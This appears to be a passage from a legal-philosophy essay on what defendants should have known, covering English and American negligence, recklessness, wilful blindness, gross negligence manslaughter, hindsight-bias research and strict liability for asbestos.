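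That limit would not rule out a bad practice that still has respectable supporters. The House of Lords addressed this problem in 1997 in the case of Patrick Bolitho, a two-year-old who suffered catastrophic brain damage after his breathing failed in a London hospital. The registrar, Dr Horn, had failed to attend him, and PolyU's *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority 1997 (House of Lords)* reports that the defendant accepted this was a breach of duty. Dr Horn said she would not have put a tube into his windpipe even if she had come, and the experts disagreed about whether that would have been a proper decision. Lord Browne-Wilkinson held that a judge may reject expert opinion that does not stand up to logical analysis. Timms Law's *Clinical Negligence* reports that he found the opinion supporting Dr Horn did stand up, and the family lost.

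The UK Supreme Court's *McCulloch and others (Appellants) v Forth Valley Health Board (Respondent) (Scotland)* (2023) restates the present rule. The profession's opinion normally decides whether a diagnosis or treatment was negligent, and a judge may reject it only "in a rare case". But since a 2015 decision, doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about a treatment's material risks and about reasonable alternatives, whatever other doctors would have said, because patients are entitled to decide which risks to run. If doctors failed to mention a risk, as in Bolam, a hospital could no longer defend them just by showing that other competent doctors also kept quiet.

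Hand's approach to tugs and McNair's approach to doctors are easier to reconcile given what judges are able to assess. A judge can see for himself that a tug needs weather forecasts, and Hand could also consider the conduct of four other masters, but few judges can decide whether a relaxant is more dangerous than a fracture. This difference gives no reason to think that doctors lag behind less often than tug owners do.

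### Later knowledge does not count

McNair warned the jury not to look "through 1957 spectacles" at what had happened in 1954. He borrowed the image from *Roe v Minister of Health*, a 1954 Court of Appeal case. Two men had been left paralysed after minor operations at a hospital in 1947. The hospital kept its glass ampoules of spinal anaesthetic in phenol, a disinfectant, and the court's explanation was that some phenol had seeped in through cracks too fine to see. If the anaesthetists had foreseen this, they could have dyed the phenol blue to reveal any contamination. But nobody had drawn attention to the danger in 1947, so the court found no negligence. Lord Justice Denning, whose judgment McNair read to the jury, said it is easy to be wise after the event and to condemn as negligence what was only a misadventure.

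Anaesthetists who stored ampoules the same way after the danger became known would have been negligent. The ampoules and the phenol were just as dangerous before the discovery, so the standard cannot be the actual danger, and it cannot be later knowledge of how things turned out either. In the 1980s case *Maynard v West Midlands Regional Health Authority*, Lord Scarman held that a patient does not prove negligence by proving that her operation was unnecessary, if a responsible body of doctors would have approved the surgeons' decision when they made it.

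Denning reasoned partly from consequences. He feared that doctors who had to pay for everything that went wrong would think more about their own safety than about their patients. This supports the result in *Roe*, but it concerns how to run hospitals. A simpler reason, which applies to shipowners as much as to doctors, is that no amount of care in 1947 would have led an ordinary anaesthetist to dye the phenol.

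### Employers must keep up, and some must do more

Some people usually learn of a risk before it becomes common knowledge. *Stokes v Guest, Keen and Nettlefold*, an English case of 1968, concerned a man who died of a cancer caused by mineral oil that soaked his clothes at work. The company's doctor knew of the danger but did not warn the men or arrange regular examinations, and the company had to pay damages. Mr Justice Swanwick held that an employer may follow a general practice that has long been free of accidents, unless common sense or newer knowledge shows that it is bad. Where knowledge is developing, an employer must keep reasonably abreast of it and apply it without too much delay. An employer who knows more than average about a risk may have to take more than average precautions.

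The UK Supreme Court's *Baker (Respondent) v Quantum Clothing Group Limited (Appellants) and others* (2011) shows how much room this leaves for disagreement. According to Solicitors Journal's *Factory fit*, all five justices accepted the *Stokes* statement of the employer's duty but still split. Mrs Baker, who lost some of her hearing, worked in a Nottinghamshire clothing factory from 1971 to 2001. Until 1989, the noise there averaged between 85 and 90 decibels over the working day. A 1972 government code of practice had recommended a limit of 90 decibels. A 1986 draft European directive proposed a lower limit, which employers generally learned of in 1988.

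The justices had to fix the date from which employers should have protected workers from noise at this level:

| Court | Employers with average knowledge | Employers who knew more |
|---|---|---|
| Court of Appeal | January 1988 | Late 1983 |
| Supreme Court, majority of three | January 1990 | Beginning of 1985 |
| Supreme Court, two dissenters | Late 1970s | Late 1970s |

(The dates are for liability in negligence.)

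The majority thought a reasonable employer could rely on the official code until 1988, and allowed two more years to bring in protection. Two companies, Courtaulds and Pretty Polly, had understood by the beginning of 1983 that some workers would suffer damage below 90 decibels, so their two years ran out in 1985. Mrs Baker's employer had only average knowledge, and she lost. The dissenters thought employers should have known from the code and other material available by 1976 that some workers were at risk below 90 decibels. They also thought ear protection would not have cost too much.

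The UK Supreme Court also interpreted a 1961 Act that required employers to keep workplaces "safe" so far as reasonably practicable. The majority held that what counts as safe depends on the knowledge and standards of the time. The dissenters argued that a workplace that deafens people is unsafe even if no one could have foreseen the harm, and that foresight matters only in deciding whether the employer could practicably have made it safe.

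The dissenters' argument about how much an employer should have understood is stronger than the majority's, if the code did show that 90 decibels would harm some people. An employer can learn from an official limit what most people consider acceptable, and can comply with that limit while knowing that it leaves some workers at risk. The majority's best reply is that small firms cannot be expected to re-examine the statistics behind official advice. This reply is strong for a firm without safety experts, but much weaker for a large firm.

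Holding better-informed employers to a higher standard can also discourage employers from learning about risks. On the majority's dates, a company that investigated noise could become liable five years before a competitor that did not, so a cynical manager might prefer to know no more than average. The duty to keep abreast limits this effect by setting a minimum for everyone, but employers who meet the minimum can still save money by learning no more. Lowering the standard for better-informed employers would be worse, because they could then knowingly deafen their workers for as long as their competitors were unaware of the risk.

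### The model that courts impute

These decisions fit together reasonably well. Let *R* be everything that a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have known at the time, including what proper inquiry would have shown. Let *K* be anything further that this defendant actually knew. The probability that matters in negligence is then

*P*(harm | act, *R* and *K*),

as a reasonable person would estimate it from that evidence. The defendant's own estimate drops out, as *Menlove* requires. What a reasonable tug owner's radio would have picked up belongs in *R*, and so does the ordinary learning of a profession. Nothing discovered later belongs in either.

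Common practice and professional opinion are evidence of what *R* contains and what a reasonable person would infer from it. That evidence is strong for a tug owner and nearly conclusive for a doctor choosing a treatment.

A defendant's actual knowledge can add to what the law holds him to know, but cannot reduce it. A shipowner whose private survey shows rot must take it into account even if his competitors have no such surveys. In principle, a careful survey that found the hull sound could also help him, because it would lower the probability of harm.

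Of the five standards, negligence law comes closest to the evidence the agent should have had. The owner in the running example is held to what he would have learned by asking in the trade. He does not have to know what the best surveyor would know, unless he had hired that surveyor. The Supreme Court's split over noise shows that *R* is not self-evident, since five judges who agreed on the law and had the same documents placed it more than ten years apart.

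### People who could not have met the standard

Some people cannot do what a reasonable person would, and if nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, it seems unfair to say that they fell short. Menlove may have been unable to understand why damp hay catches fire. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the English Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a competent, experienced driver after she injured her instructor on her third lesson, although she was doing her best.

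One reply is that excusing such people would be unfair to those they hurt. In *The Common Law* (1881), the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes accepted that Heaven may make allowances for a man born hasty and awkward, but argued that his slips trouble his neighbours as much as if he had been careless. If Menlove does not pay for the cottages, their owner must, even though the owner had even less to do with the fire and no way of knowing how intelligent Menlove was.

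This reply is right about Menlove, but fairness to victims can't be the only consideration. If it were, anyone who caused harm would have to pay for it, whether or not anyone could have foreseen it. Yet the two men paralysed in *Roe* received nothing, though they suffered more than Menlove's neighbour and were just as innocent. To explain why negligence stops at what a reasonable person would have known, we must also consider people's interest in being free to act without paying for every accident. A common standard divides the risks between victims and those who cause harm. Everyone owes others ordinary care and can expect it in return, and people bear the losses that such care would not have prevented.

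Tony Honoré gave a different defence in *Responsibility and Luck* (1988). He accepted that the standard can make people liable for shortcomings they could not help, and treated this as a form of strict liability that still needs justifying. He argued that we already give people credit for outcomes that were partly luck. An investor keeps the profit from a successful hunch, and a striker gets credit for a lucky goal. Honoré compared acting to betting on how things will turn out, and held that someone who takes the winnings should also bear the losses. He thought this was fair if the system is impartial, applies to everyone in turn, and benefits people over time. That excludes people who lack the basic capacity to make choices and carry them out, because they would lose more than they won.

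Honoré's argument fits the shipowner, who would have kept the profits of a safe voyage. It also fits the learner driver fairly well, since she gains the freedom to drive. It is least convincing for someone who has little more than the minimum capacity. He may lose most of his bets over his life, and the benefits others get from the system do little to make up for his losses.

However, there are fewer such people than the objection suggests. Someone who cannot judge a risk can often tell that others judge it better. Menlove did not need to understand how hay catches fire, because his neighbours had warned him of the risk. For people who cannot tell even that much, the objection shows that a finding of negligence is weak evidence that the defendant is to blame. The court has decided that he should bear the loss, which is a separate question from whether he had an excuse. Criminal courts have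 more reason to consider excuses, because they punish people.

### Judging foresight after the event

A court deciding what someone should have foreseen already knows what happened. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the classic experiments on how knowing an outcome affects people's judgement of how likely it was. He gave people a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who did not know the outcome gave a British victory a probability of about 34 per cent on average. People who had read that the British won gave it about 57 per cent. Those told that one of the other outcomes had occurred also gave that outcome a higher probability. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have done without knowing the outcome, and they still gave inflated estimates.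 This tendency is now called *hindsight bias*.

Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested the effect of hindsight on judgments of negligence in 1995. Participants considered whether a city should pay someone to operate a drawbridge through the winter to prevent a flood. Some acted as officials deciding beforehand, and 24 per cent of them thought the precaution was necessary. Others acted as jurors after a flood, with the same evidence about the risk, and 57 per cent of them found the city negligent for not taking it. The participants used the same threshold, a 10 per cent chance of a flood, so the two groups differed mainly over *P*, the probability of harm in Hand's formula. A third group received instructions designed to counteract hindsight, but these made no significant difference.

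Chen, Feldman and colleagues repeated one of Fischhoff's experiments with 890 participants in 2021 and again found clear hindsight bias. Judges show this bias too. When Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001) asked 167 American magistrate judges which result of an appeal had been most likely, the judges tended to choose whichever result the researchers had told them was the real one. Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan reported in 2016 that German judges also showed hindsight bias when they assessed negligence.

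Some of the shift could be reasonable. Suppose a juror thinks it equally likely that the yearly chance of a flood was 1 per cent or 20 per cent, which averages 10.5 per cent. If a flood then occurs, she should put the odds on the higher figure at 20 to 1, and her average rises to about 19 per cent. She has learned something about the river that the city did not know when it made its decision, so she must not use it to judge what the city should have foreseen. This is hard because she has to hold two estimates in mind and apply the one she now knows is less informed.

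Courts can warn the jury about hindsight, as McNair did, though Kamin and Rachlinski's results suggest that warnings do little. They can also exclude misleading evidence. Federal courts in the United States, for example, do not let claimants prove negligence by showing that the defendant took new precautions after the accident. The jury in Bolam's case, by contrast, heard that Allfrey used relaxants for every patient in the week after Bolam's injury, so McNair had to explain that a doctor who has just had a disaster may sensibly change his methods until he understands what went wrong, without admitting that his old ones were bad.

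The most useful remedy for hindsight is evidence that dates from before the harm. In the tug case, Hand valued the decisions of the four masters who sheltered because they had made them "in the very circumstances", before the gale. He gave less weight to the testimony of the *Hooper*'s master that he too would have turned back, because the lawyer's question had called the forecast a "storm warning". Even so, the Second Circuit remarked that masters who sheltered would have been "amply vindicated by what followed", although what followed has no bearing on what the forecast justified.

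Custom, official codes and professional opinion also record what people thought before anyone was hurt, which is a better reason to defer to them than respect for a trade's wisdom. A jury that knows about the gale will probably exaggerate how foreseeable it was, and Rachlinski has argued that courts rely on such standards partly to avoid judging in hindsight. But a court that follows them closely will miss cases in which everyone was too slow to take a precaution. For example, a jury that looked only at what other owners did would never have required a radio.

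## Does criminal law excuse a person who did not see the risk?

If Menlove had not had to pay for the burnt cottages, their owner would have borne the loss. A criminal court does not have to choose between two people in this way, because nobody else goes to prison if it acquits the defendant. A conviction also condemns the defendant and may put him in prison for years. Criminal law therefore usually requires a guilty state of mind, or *mens rea*, and for most serious offences the accused's own beliefs matter far more than they would in a negligence case. English courts have still convicted people of serious crimes when they never noticed the danger, and they still do in manslaughter cases.

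### Recklessness in England

The leading case on recklessness used to be *Cunningham* (1957). Roy Cunningham pulled a gas meter off a cellar wall to steal the money in it. Gas seeped through the wall into the next house and partly asphyxiated a woman asleep there. The offence required him to have acted "maliciously", and the trial judge told the jury that this meant "wickedly". The Court of Criminal Appeal quashed the conviction. It held that the wickedness of the theft was not enough, because malice required Cunningham to have intended this kind of harm, or to have foreseen that it might happen and gone ahead anyway.

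In 1981 the House of Lords, then the highest British court, adopted a harsher test for criminal damage. James Caldwell had a grievance against a hotel owner, got drunk and set fire to the hotel while guests were inside. He said it had never crossed his mind that he might endanger anyone's life. Lord Diplock held that a person is reckless if his act creates an obvious risk and he either recognises some risk or gives the possibility no thought. "Obvious" meant obvious to a reasonable adult. In *Elliott v C* (1983), a fourteen-year-old girl with learning difficulties set fire to a shed with white spirit. The magistrates found that she would not have seen the danger even if she had thought about it, but the appeal court held her reckless.

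Diplock's test was also oddly lenient towards people who thought about a risk and wrongly decided that there was none. Clifford's shipowner considered whether his ship was safe and persuaded himself that it was. Under the test's wording he was probably not reckless, whereas an owner who had never thought about an obvious danger would have been. A later proposal defined a separate fault of "heedlessness", which meant failing to think about a risk that any reasonable person would find obvious. Glanville Williams, in *The unresolved problem of recklessness*, dismissed this as *Caldwell* under a new name.

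The House of Lords overruled *Caldwell* in 2003, in *R v G & R*. Two boys aged 11 and 12 had lit some newspapers behind a shop and thrown them under a wheelie bin. They left, assuming that the fire would burn itself out, but it spread to the shop and did over £1 million of damage. The Lords quashed their convictions. Lord Bingham accepted that one could fairly call a person stupid or unimaginative for not seeing a risk, but he did not think that either failing deserved conviction for a serious crime.

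A person is now reckless about a result if he is aware of a risk that it will happen and it is unreasonable, in the circumstances known to him, to take that risk. The first part of this test depends on what he believes, but the court decides what is reasonable. An owner who puts the probability of rot at 0.1 is therefore reckless even if he sincerely thinks that is an acceptable risk for a crew. An owner who puts it at 0.002 is aware of some risk, but by his estimate it is too small to justify the cost of repairs. He is probably not reckless, even if his estimate is absurd.

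The test is harder on someone who suppressed a doubt than on someone who never had one. In *Stephenson* (1979), the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction of a man with schizophrenia who had lit a fire in a straw stack to keep warm, because his illness might have prevented him from seeing the danger. But the judges added that a risk need only have entered the accused's mind, even if he then suppressed it. That description fits Clifford's owner but not his son, who grew up hearing that old ships are the safest.

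Drunkenness is an exception. English courts do not let a defendant rely on voluntary intoxication to show that he was unaware of a risk, so Caldwell would probably have lost under the new test as well. The courts trace his ignorance back to the drinking, whether or not he foresaw when he started drinking that he might set fire to anything. The reasoning is similar to that behind the laws Aristotle cites, which doubled the penalty for drunken offences.

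### The American definitions

American lawyers often start from the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a model for state legislatures. Section 2.02(2) defines both recklessness and negligence by reference to a "substantial and unjustifiable" risk. A reckless person consciously disregards the risk, and doing so is a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation. A negligent person should be aware of the risk but is not, and his failure to perceive it is a gross deviation from the care a reasonable person would take.

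Under both definitions, the jury starts from the circumstances the accused knew of. This starting point and the requirement of a gross deviation make criminal negligence in the Code narrower than civil negligence. Where a statute does not specify a state of mind, the Code requires at least recklessness. It also treats negligent homicide as a less serious crime than reckless homicide.

The United States Supreme Court relied on this idea of recklessness in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a case about threatening messages. Prosecutors must show that the sender consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take his words as threats of violence. Showing that a reasonable person would have recognised that risk is not enough.

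### Wilful blindness

Some offences require the accused to have known a fact, such as that there were drugs in his car. This gives a smuggler a reason not to look. In *United States v. Jewell* (1976), Charles Jewell had driven a car from Mexico into the United States with 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment. He had noticed the compartment but said he did not know what was in it. The trial judge told the jurors that they could convict him even if he was not aware of the marijuana, as long as he was ignorant only because he had deliberately avoided learning the truth. A majority of the federal appeals court for the western states upheld the conviction, reasoning that deliberate ignorance is as culpable as positive knowledge.

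Anthony Kennedy, later a Supreme Court justice, dissented. He preferred the definition in section 2.02(7) of the Code, under which a person knows that a fact exists if he is aware of a high probability that it does, unless he actually believes it does not. The instruction in Jewell's trial left out both parts of this definition. Kennedy imagined a child on holiday in Mexico whose mother gives him a gift-wrapped package. The child might decide to take it home without finding out what is inside, but he would be entirely innocent unless he thought it very likely that it contained drugs.

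The Code's definition does not mention avoidance. A driver who was almost sure that his car contained drugs but had no way to check would know it in the Code's sense. In *United States v. Giovannetti* (1990), Judge Richard Posner held that a jury could not convict a defendant for willful blindness unless he had deliberately avoided learning the truth. A man named Janis had rented a house to gamblers, who took bets there. The house was on a side street near his route to work, and he could easily have driven past to see what was going on. Posner held that failing to do so showed only a lack of curiosity. Janis would have been avoiding the truth if the house had stood on his usual route and he had taken another road to avoid seeing it.

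The Supreme Court combined the two ideas in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011). A company had copied a deep fryer and then asked a lawyer whether its own fryer infringed any patents, without telling him that it was a copy. This was a civil case, but the Court took its test from criminal law. To be wilfully blind, a defendant must:

1. believe that there is a high probability that a fact exists; and
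2. take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it.

Few of the shipowners in the running example would meet these conditions. An owner who puts the probability of rot at 0.1 takes a reckless risk by sailing, but he does not think rot highly probable. An owner who strongly suspects rot but never orders a survey has not clearly *acted* to avoid finding out, whereas one who sends back a surveyor's report unopened has. Posner's distinction between these two owners is useful as evidence, because people fail to inquire for many innocent reasons but seldom have an innocent reason to return a report unopened. It is a poorer measure of blame, because an owner who thinks his ship is probably rotten and does nothing is about as dangerous to his crew as the one who returned the report.

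### Are the wilfully blind as culpable as those who know?

The majority in *Jewell* needed to claim that wilful ignorance is as culpable as knowledge because the statute required knowledge and Jewell might not have had it. Douglas Husak and Craig Callender argued in a 1994 article that a wilfully ignorant person is not always as much to blame as someone who does the same thing knowingly.

Suppose two couriers carry identical suitcases of drugs. The first has seen the drugs. The second thinks the probability that his suitcase contains drugs is 0.8, and deliberately does not look. If blame for carrying the suitcase were proportional to that probability, the second courier's would be a fifth less than the first's. But unlike the first courier, he also chose not to find out when he could have.

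Alexander Sarch defends a restricted version of the equal culpability claim in articles and in *Criminally Ignorant* (2019). On his view, people have a duty to inform themselves before they risk doing serious harm, and wilful ignorance is as culpable as knowledge only when they breach that duty badly enough to make up for the missing knowledge. A courier who keeps the suitcase shut so that he can deny everything later, and who would carry the drugs even if he knew about them, may well be as much to blame as one who looked. A courier who keeps it shut because he fears its owner will beat him for opening it is probably less to blame.

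Sarch's version is more plausible than the one in *Jewell*, but the two requirements in *Global-Tech* do not match it. A courier who wants deniability and one who is afraid both meet those requirements, because both strongly suspect drugs and deliberately avoid looking. Kennedy, the only dissenter in *Global-Tech*, objected that wilful blindness is not knowledge, and that judges should not extend a statute to people it does not cover merely because they seem just as bad. Legislators could meet this objection by making wilful blindness sufficient for the offence, or by creating a separate offence with its own sentence.

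### Gross negligence manslaughter

Under English law, a jury can convict a person of manslaughter even if they never thought of the risk. In *Adomako* (1994), the House of Lords upheld the conviction of an anaesthetist who failed for several minutes to notice that his patient's breathing tube had disconnected. Lord Mackay held that the ordinary rules of negligence determine whether the defendant breached a duty of care. If the breach caused the death, the jury must decide whether, given the risk of death, the conduct was bad enough to be a crime.

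Lord Mackay admitted that this test is somewhat circular, because the jury decides whether the conduct is a crime by asking whether it is bad enough to be one. In the Court of Appeal's *Regina v Rajeev Srivastava*, two doctors who had failed to treat a patient's infection argued unsuccessfully that the offence was too uncertain to be compatible with the European Convention on Human Rights. But judges now give juries firmer guidance. According to the CPS's *Gross Negligence Manslaughter*, which guides prosecutors in England and Wales, even very serious mistakes are "nowhere near enough", and the conduct must be truly exceptionally bad.

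The prosecution must also show that the risk of death was "serious and obvious", and that a prudent person in the same position would have foreseen it. A risk of serious injury is not enough. Civil courts have no such requirement. To apply it, a criminal court must decide what this prudent person knows.

### The optometrist who did not look

In *Honey Maria Rose v R* (2017), the Court of Appeal decided whether the law excuses a defendant who did not see a risk because of her own breach of duty. In February 2012, Joanne Barker took her seven-year-old son, Vincent, for a routine eye test in Ipswich. An assistant photographed the backs of his eyes, and the optometrist, Honey Rose, then examined him. She recorded no concerns and set his next appointment for a year later. In July, Vincent fell ill at school and died that evening of acute hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid in the brain.

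The photographs showed swelling of the optic nerve. An expert said that any competent optometrist who saw them would have urgently referred Vincent to a hospital, and surgeons could have treated him at any time before he collapsed. Optometrists have a statutory duty to examine the inside of the eye, but Rose did not do so properly. At Work Partnership's *Legal News* reports that she seems to have looked at the wrong images, perhaps another patient's. A jury convicted her of manslaughter, and the judge gave her a two-year suspended sentence.

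The prosecution's case depended on treating Rose as if she knew what a proper examination would have shown. The Court of Appeal rejected this and quashed her conviction. The case summary *Rose v Regina* records that the court held a jury must judge the risk "objectively and prospectively as at the moment of breach, not but for the breach". The jury may ask what a reasonable optometrist would have foreseen from the information Rose had, but may not add to it the swollen nerves she would have seen if she had done her job.

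The court was following *Rudling*, a 2016 decision about a GP who did not arrange to urgently see a sick boy after a telephone call about him, and who was prosecuted when the boy died of a rare disease. The judges held that being unable to rule out a danger to life is different from facing an obvious risk of death. Sir Brian Leveson, who gave the judgment in Rose's case, added the practical objection that, on the prosecution's approach, professionals who negligently omitted routine eye or blood tests could be guilty of manslaughter whenever the test would have revealed a fatal condition, even if they had no reason to expect it.

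In a civil case, *R*, the knowledge that courts impute to a reasonable person, includes what proper inquiry would have shown. Under *Rose*, *R* excludes anything the defendant would have learned only by doing what she failed to do. She is held to the second of the five standards, the agent's evidence as a competent person would interpret it. The photographs were on the shop's computer before the examination, so they were within easy reach, like the papers in the shipowner's desk, but for manslaughter such evidence does not count as evidence she had.

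### Does *Rose* reward the more careless defendant?

The court overturned Rose's conviction because she had not looked at Vincent's photographs and so did not know about the swelling, even though her failure to look was itself a breach of duty. An optometrist who had seen the swelling and sent him home could have gone to prison. Optometry Australia reports that the boy's parents thought the court should have upheld the conviction, and that they said Rose had also falsified his notes. Mullock (2018), in *Gross Negligence (Medical) Manslaughter and the Puzzling Implications of Negligent Ignorance*, describes the decision as a subtle change to the *Adomako* test.

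The result is less strange when we compare the risks each optometrist took. Suppose, with invented figures, that one in 50,000 children without worrying symptoms has a swollen optic nerve and will die without treatment. An optometrist who fails to look at the eyes of a child without such symptoms then takes a 1 in 50,000 risk of the child's death. If half of the children with visible swelling will die without treatment, an optometrist who sees the swelling and does nothing takes a risk 25,000 times as great. She is far more careless of the child's life, even though the other optometrist does less of her job.

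This defence works for a single lapse. But an optometrist who never examines the back of anyone's eyes, and sees 10,000 such children over the years, has about an 18 per cent chance of letting at least one die. A court that considers each appointment separately will miss this serious risk.

Rose still faced consequences. Sir Brian Leveson said that the decision did not condone her negligence, as the Newham Recorder reported, and CMS's *Optometrist cleared of gross negligence manslaughter by the Court of Appeal* records that her regulator later suspended her. Both responses suit a failure to follow a routine meant to catch rare dangers. The decision is harder to defend when applied to someone who avoids a test for fear of the result, but such a person already has grounds for suspicion, which the jury can consider.

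### The trench and the takeaway

Mullock reads *Rose* as requiring a risk that *was* obvious to the defendant, not one that ought to have been. This reading goes too far if it means the defendant must actually have seen the risk. In *Winterton v R* (2018), a Court of Appeal case, Andrew Winterton managed a building site where contractors dug a drainage trench about two metres deep with vertical, unsupported sides. An expert said the trench should have been 4.6 metres wide at the top because the soil was loose. The trench collapsed and killed a labourer, Shane Wilkinson.

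Winterton visited the site every day but said he had never seen the trench open in a dangerous state. The judge told the jurors they could convict him if he knew of the danger *or should have known* of it. His lawyers argued that *Rose* ruled this out. The Court of Appeal disagreed and upheld his conviction, because anyone in his position who looked at the trench would have seen that it would collapse sooner or later. By contrast, Vincent had no symptoms that should have alerted Rose.

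This distinction is less clear than the court suggested. If Winterton really had not seen the sides of the trench, he too lacked information he would have had if he had done his job. His conviction is better justified by what he must have known anyway. A site manager who knows that men are digging a deep trench in loose soil has strong reason to think that someone may die unless he checks it, whereas an optometrist who examines a child with no worrying symptoms has hardly any reason to think so.

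The Court of Appeal's *Mohammed Abdul Kuddus v The Queen* (2019) concerned Kuddus, who owned a takeaway restaurant and was one of its chefs. Megan Lee, who was 15, ordered a meal through a website, and her friend wrote "nuts, prawns" in the comments box. The manager, Harun Rashid, saw the note but did not take it seriously. The food contained peanut protein, and Lee died two days later. Nobody had told Kuddus about the note, and the restaurant had no written procedures for handling allergens. The jury convicted both men of manslaughter.

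Kuddus first argued that there had been no serious risk of death, because Megan's doctors and parents had thought her allergy was mild. The court rejected this because the relevant risk was the risk to people with declared nut allergies, the group to whom the restaurant owed the duty, and not the risk that someone who knew her medical history would have assigned to her. The defendants knew nothing of that history, so it would be odd if it could help them. But the court insisted that there must actually be a serious and obvious risk to the group, and that a death does not prove there was one.

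His other argument succeeded. The trial judge had treated notice to the restaurant as notice to its owner, but the Court of Appeal quashed his manslaughter conviction because he knew nothing of Megan's allergy. The court held that foreseeing only a chance that a risk of death might arise is not enough to convict.

Taken literally, this distinction makes little sense, because a chance of a risk is itself a smaller risk. A shipowner who knows only that his hull may be rotten already runs some risk of sinking. The court must mean that the risk to any particular customer was too small or too remote before someone declared an allergy. But over a year of orders, the risk from having no system is much larger. Four other customers had mentioned allergens in the three months up to Megan's order. The judges seem to have recognised this difficulty, since they warned owners against staying "unsighted"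 and left open the possibility that failing to set up protective systems could justify a conviction in another case. Kuddus remained guilty of health and safety and food safety offences.

| Defendant | What the defendant had to go on | What the defendant missed | Manslaughter conviction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adomako | An anaesthetised patient in his care | A disconnected breathing tube | Upheld |
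| Rose | A child with no worrying symptoms | Swelling visible in photographs | Quashed |
| Winterton | A deep trench in loose soil on his site | Its unsupported sides, by his account | Upheld |
| Kuddus | A kitchen without allergen controls | A customer's note | Quashed |

In *Broughton* (2020), the Court of Appeal restated the requirements for the offence and kept the rule in *Rose*. The risk of death must be serious, meaning much more than minimal or remote. It must also be obvious, meaning glaring, not something that further investigation might reveal. An owner who skips a survey of a ship that looks sound would therefore probably not be guilty of manslaughter. Clifford's owner is more likely to be convicted, because a jury might think that what he knew about his ship already made the risk obvious.

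### Should the state punish people for not noticing?

H. L. A. Hart defended punishment for negligence in a 1961 essay. His opponents argued that a person who did not think of a danger had a blank mind, and so could not have a guilty mind. Hart replied that negligence is a failure to meet a standard, not a state of mind. A workman who throws slates from a roof into a busy street without looking has done something wrong even if he never thought about passers-by, and his failure to think of them is not a good excuse if he could have done so.

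Hart argued that fairness requires that people had the capacity to obey the law and a fair opportunity to use it. He therefore proposed two questions. Did the accused fail to take precautions that any reasonable person with normal capacities would have taken? Could the accused, given his own mental and physical capacities, have taken them? The girl in *Elliott* would be excused under the second question because she could not have seen the danger. A test based on awareness acquits her too, but it also acquits an adult who could easily have noticed the danger and did not bother.

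Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler Ferzan argue in *Crime and Culpability* (2009), written with Stephen Morse, that people are never culpable for risks they are unaware of. They imagine parents who leave a small child in the bath when guests arrive, intending to return in a moment. The guests distract them, and the child drowns. The parents may deserve punishment for any risk they consciously took in leaving the room. But once they have forgotten the child, nothing in their minds prompts them to go back, so Alexander and Ferzan think the parents have no real control over their failure to return. This is close to the regress argument, although it does not require the parents to have believed they were acting wrongly in order to be culpable.

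Alexander and Ferzan also object to the reasonable person standard. If the reasonable person has all the accused's beliefs, he will overlook the same risk. If he knows every fact, there are no risks for him, because he knows whether the child will drown. He must therefore know something in between, and they see no principled way to say what.

This objection is strong against anyone who thinks the facts of a case alone determine what a reasonable person would have known. *Winterton* and *Rose* show how much can depend on where judges draw the line. But people can have good reasons for a line that is partly conventional. Patients rely on an anaesthetist to watch the breathing tube, and he accepts that responsibility when he takes the job. The court can expect him to check the tube even if he doesn't know everything about the patient.

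Lack of control is a better reason for doubt. An anaesthetist can train himself to check the tube every minute, and the threat of prison may encourage him to do so, but one afternoon he may still fail to notice something without choosing to ignore it. Hart's answer depends on the anaesthetist having been *able* to notice, which is as hard to establish as it was for Alessandra, who forgot the dog in her van. This difficulty is a good reason to require an exceptionally bad failure before convicting anyone, since a long or repeated lapse is better evidence than a brief one that the person could have noticed.

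English courts do not separately ask Hart's second question, whether the defendant could have done better. They decide whether a trainee breached his duty of care by comparing him with a competent person in the same role. But the CPS guidance accepts that inadequate training can affect whether the breach was gross, so a jury can consider Hart's question at that stage.

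## Who bears the loss when nobody could have known?

Excusing a person who could not have noticed a danger leaves someone else with the loss. The two men paralysed in *Roe* bore their own losses, because in 1947 no ordinary care would have revealed the danger. Suppose the shipowner hires the best surveyor alive, who finds nothing, and the ship then sinks because of a kind of decay nobody has yet discovered. The owner acted well unless we judge him by facts that nobody knew. He is not to blame, but his sailors are dead and their families have lost their income.

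Under *strict liability*, a defendant must pay for certain kinds of harm even if he took all reasonable care. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, treats negligence as the dominant rule and strict liability as a rule mainly for especially dangerous activities. Many countries also apply it to makers of defective products. Its defenders often argue that when a shipowner and his sailors are equally innocent, the owner should bear the loss because he chose the voyage and would have kept the profit. This argument does not depend on what anyone knew, so it seems to cover undiscoverable dangers too. In practice, most strict liability for products still depends to some extent on what people could have known.

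### Asbestos and the expert's knowledge

Clarence Borel installed industrial insulation, mostly in Texas, from 1936 to 1969. Asbestos dust covered his clothes, and he blew it out of his nostrils by the handful. He knew the dust was bad for him, but he and his workmates thought it dissolved in the lungs. In 1969 doctors found that he had asbestosis, irreversible scarring of the lungs, and a year later they removed his right lung because of mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. He died before the trial. The jury found most of the defendant manufacturers negligent, but also found Borel careless of his own safety. His widow won on strict liability, and the Fifth Circuit upheld the verdict in *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973).

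She complained that the makers had not warned him. Under Texas law, a seller had to warn only of dangers that were reasonably foreseeable when it sold the product, so strict liability for failing to warn was close to negligence. But the judges held each maker to the knowledge and skill of an expert. It had to keep up with scientific discoveries, test its own products, and do more research the more dangerous the product was.

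The asbestos makers fell far short of this. A doctor in England had described asbestosis in a textile worker in 1924, and American doctors had reported it in insulation workers by 1934. The Fifth Circuit noted that no maker had warned the insulators or tested how its products affected them. The most reassuring study, a 1945 survey of insulation workers in navy shipyards, found only three cases and concluded that the work was relatively safe. But 95 per cent of the men had done the job for less than ten years, and asbestosis generally takes ten to twenty-five years or more to appear. An expert who knew this could have seen that the survey was weak evidence about the risk of a whole career. In 1965 researchers examined 1,522 insulation workers and found signs of asbestosis in almost half, and in over 90 per cent of those with more than forty years' experience.

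### Refusing the defence, then restoring it

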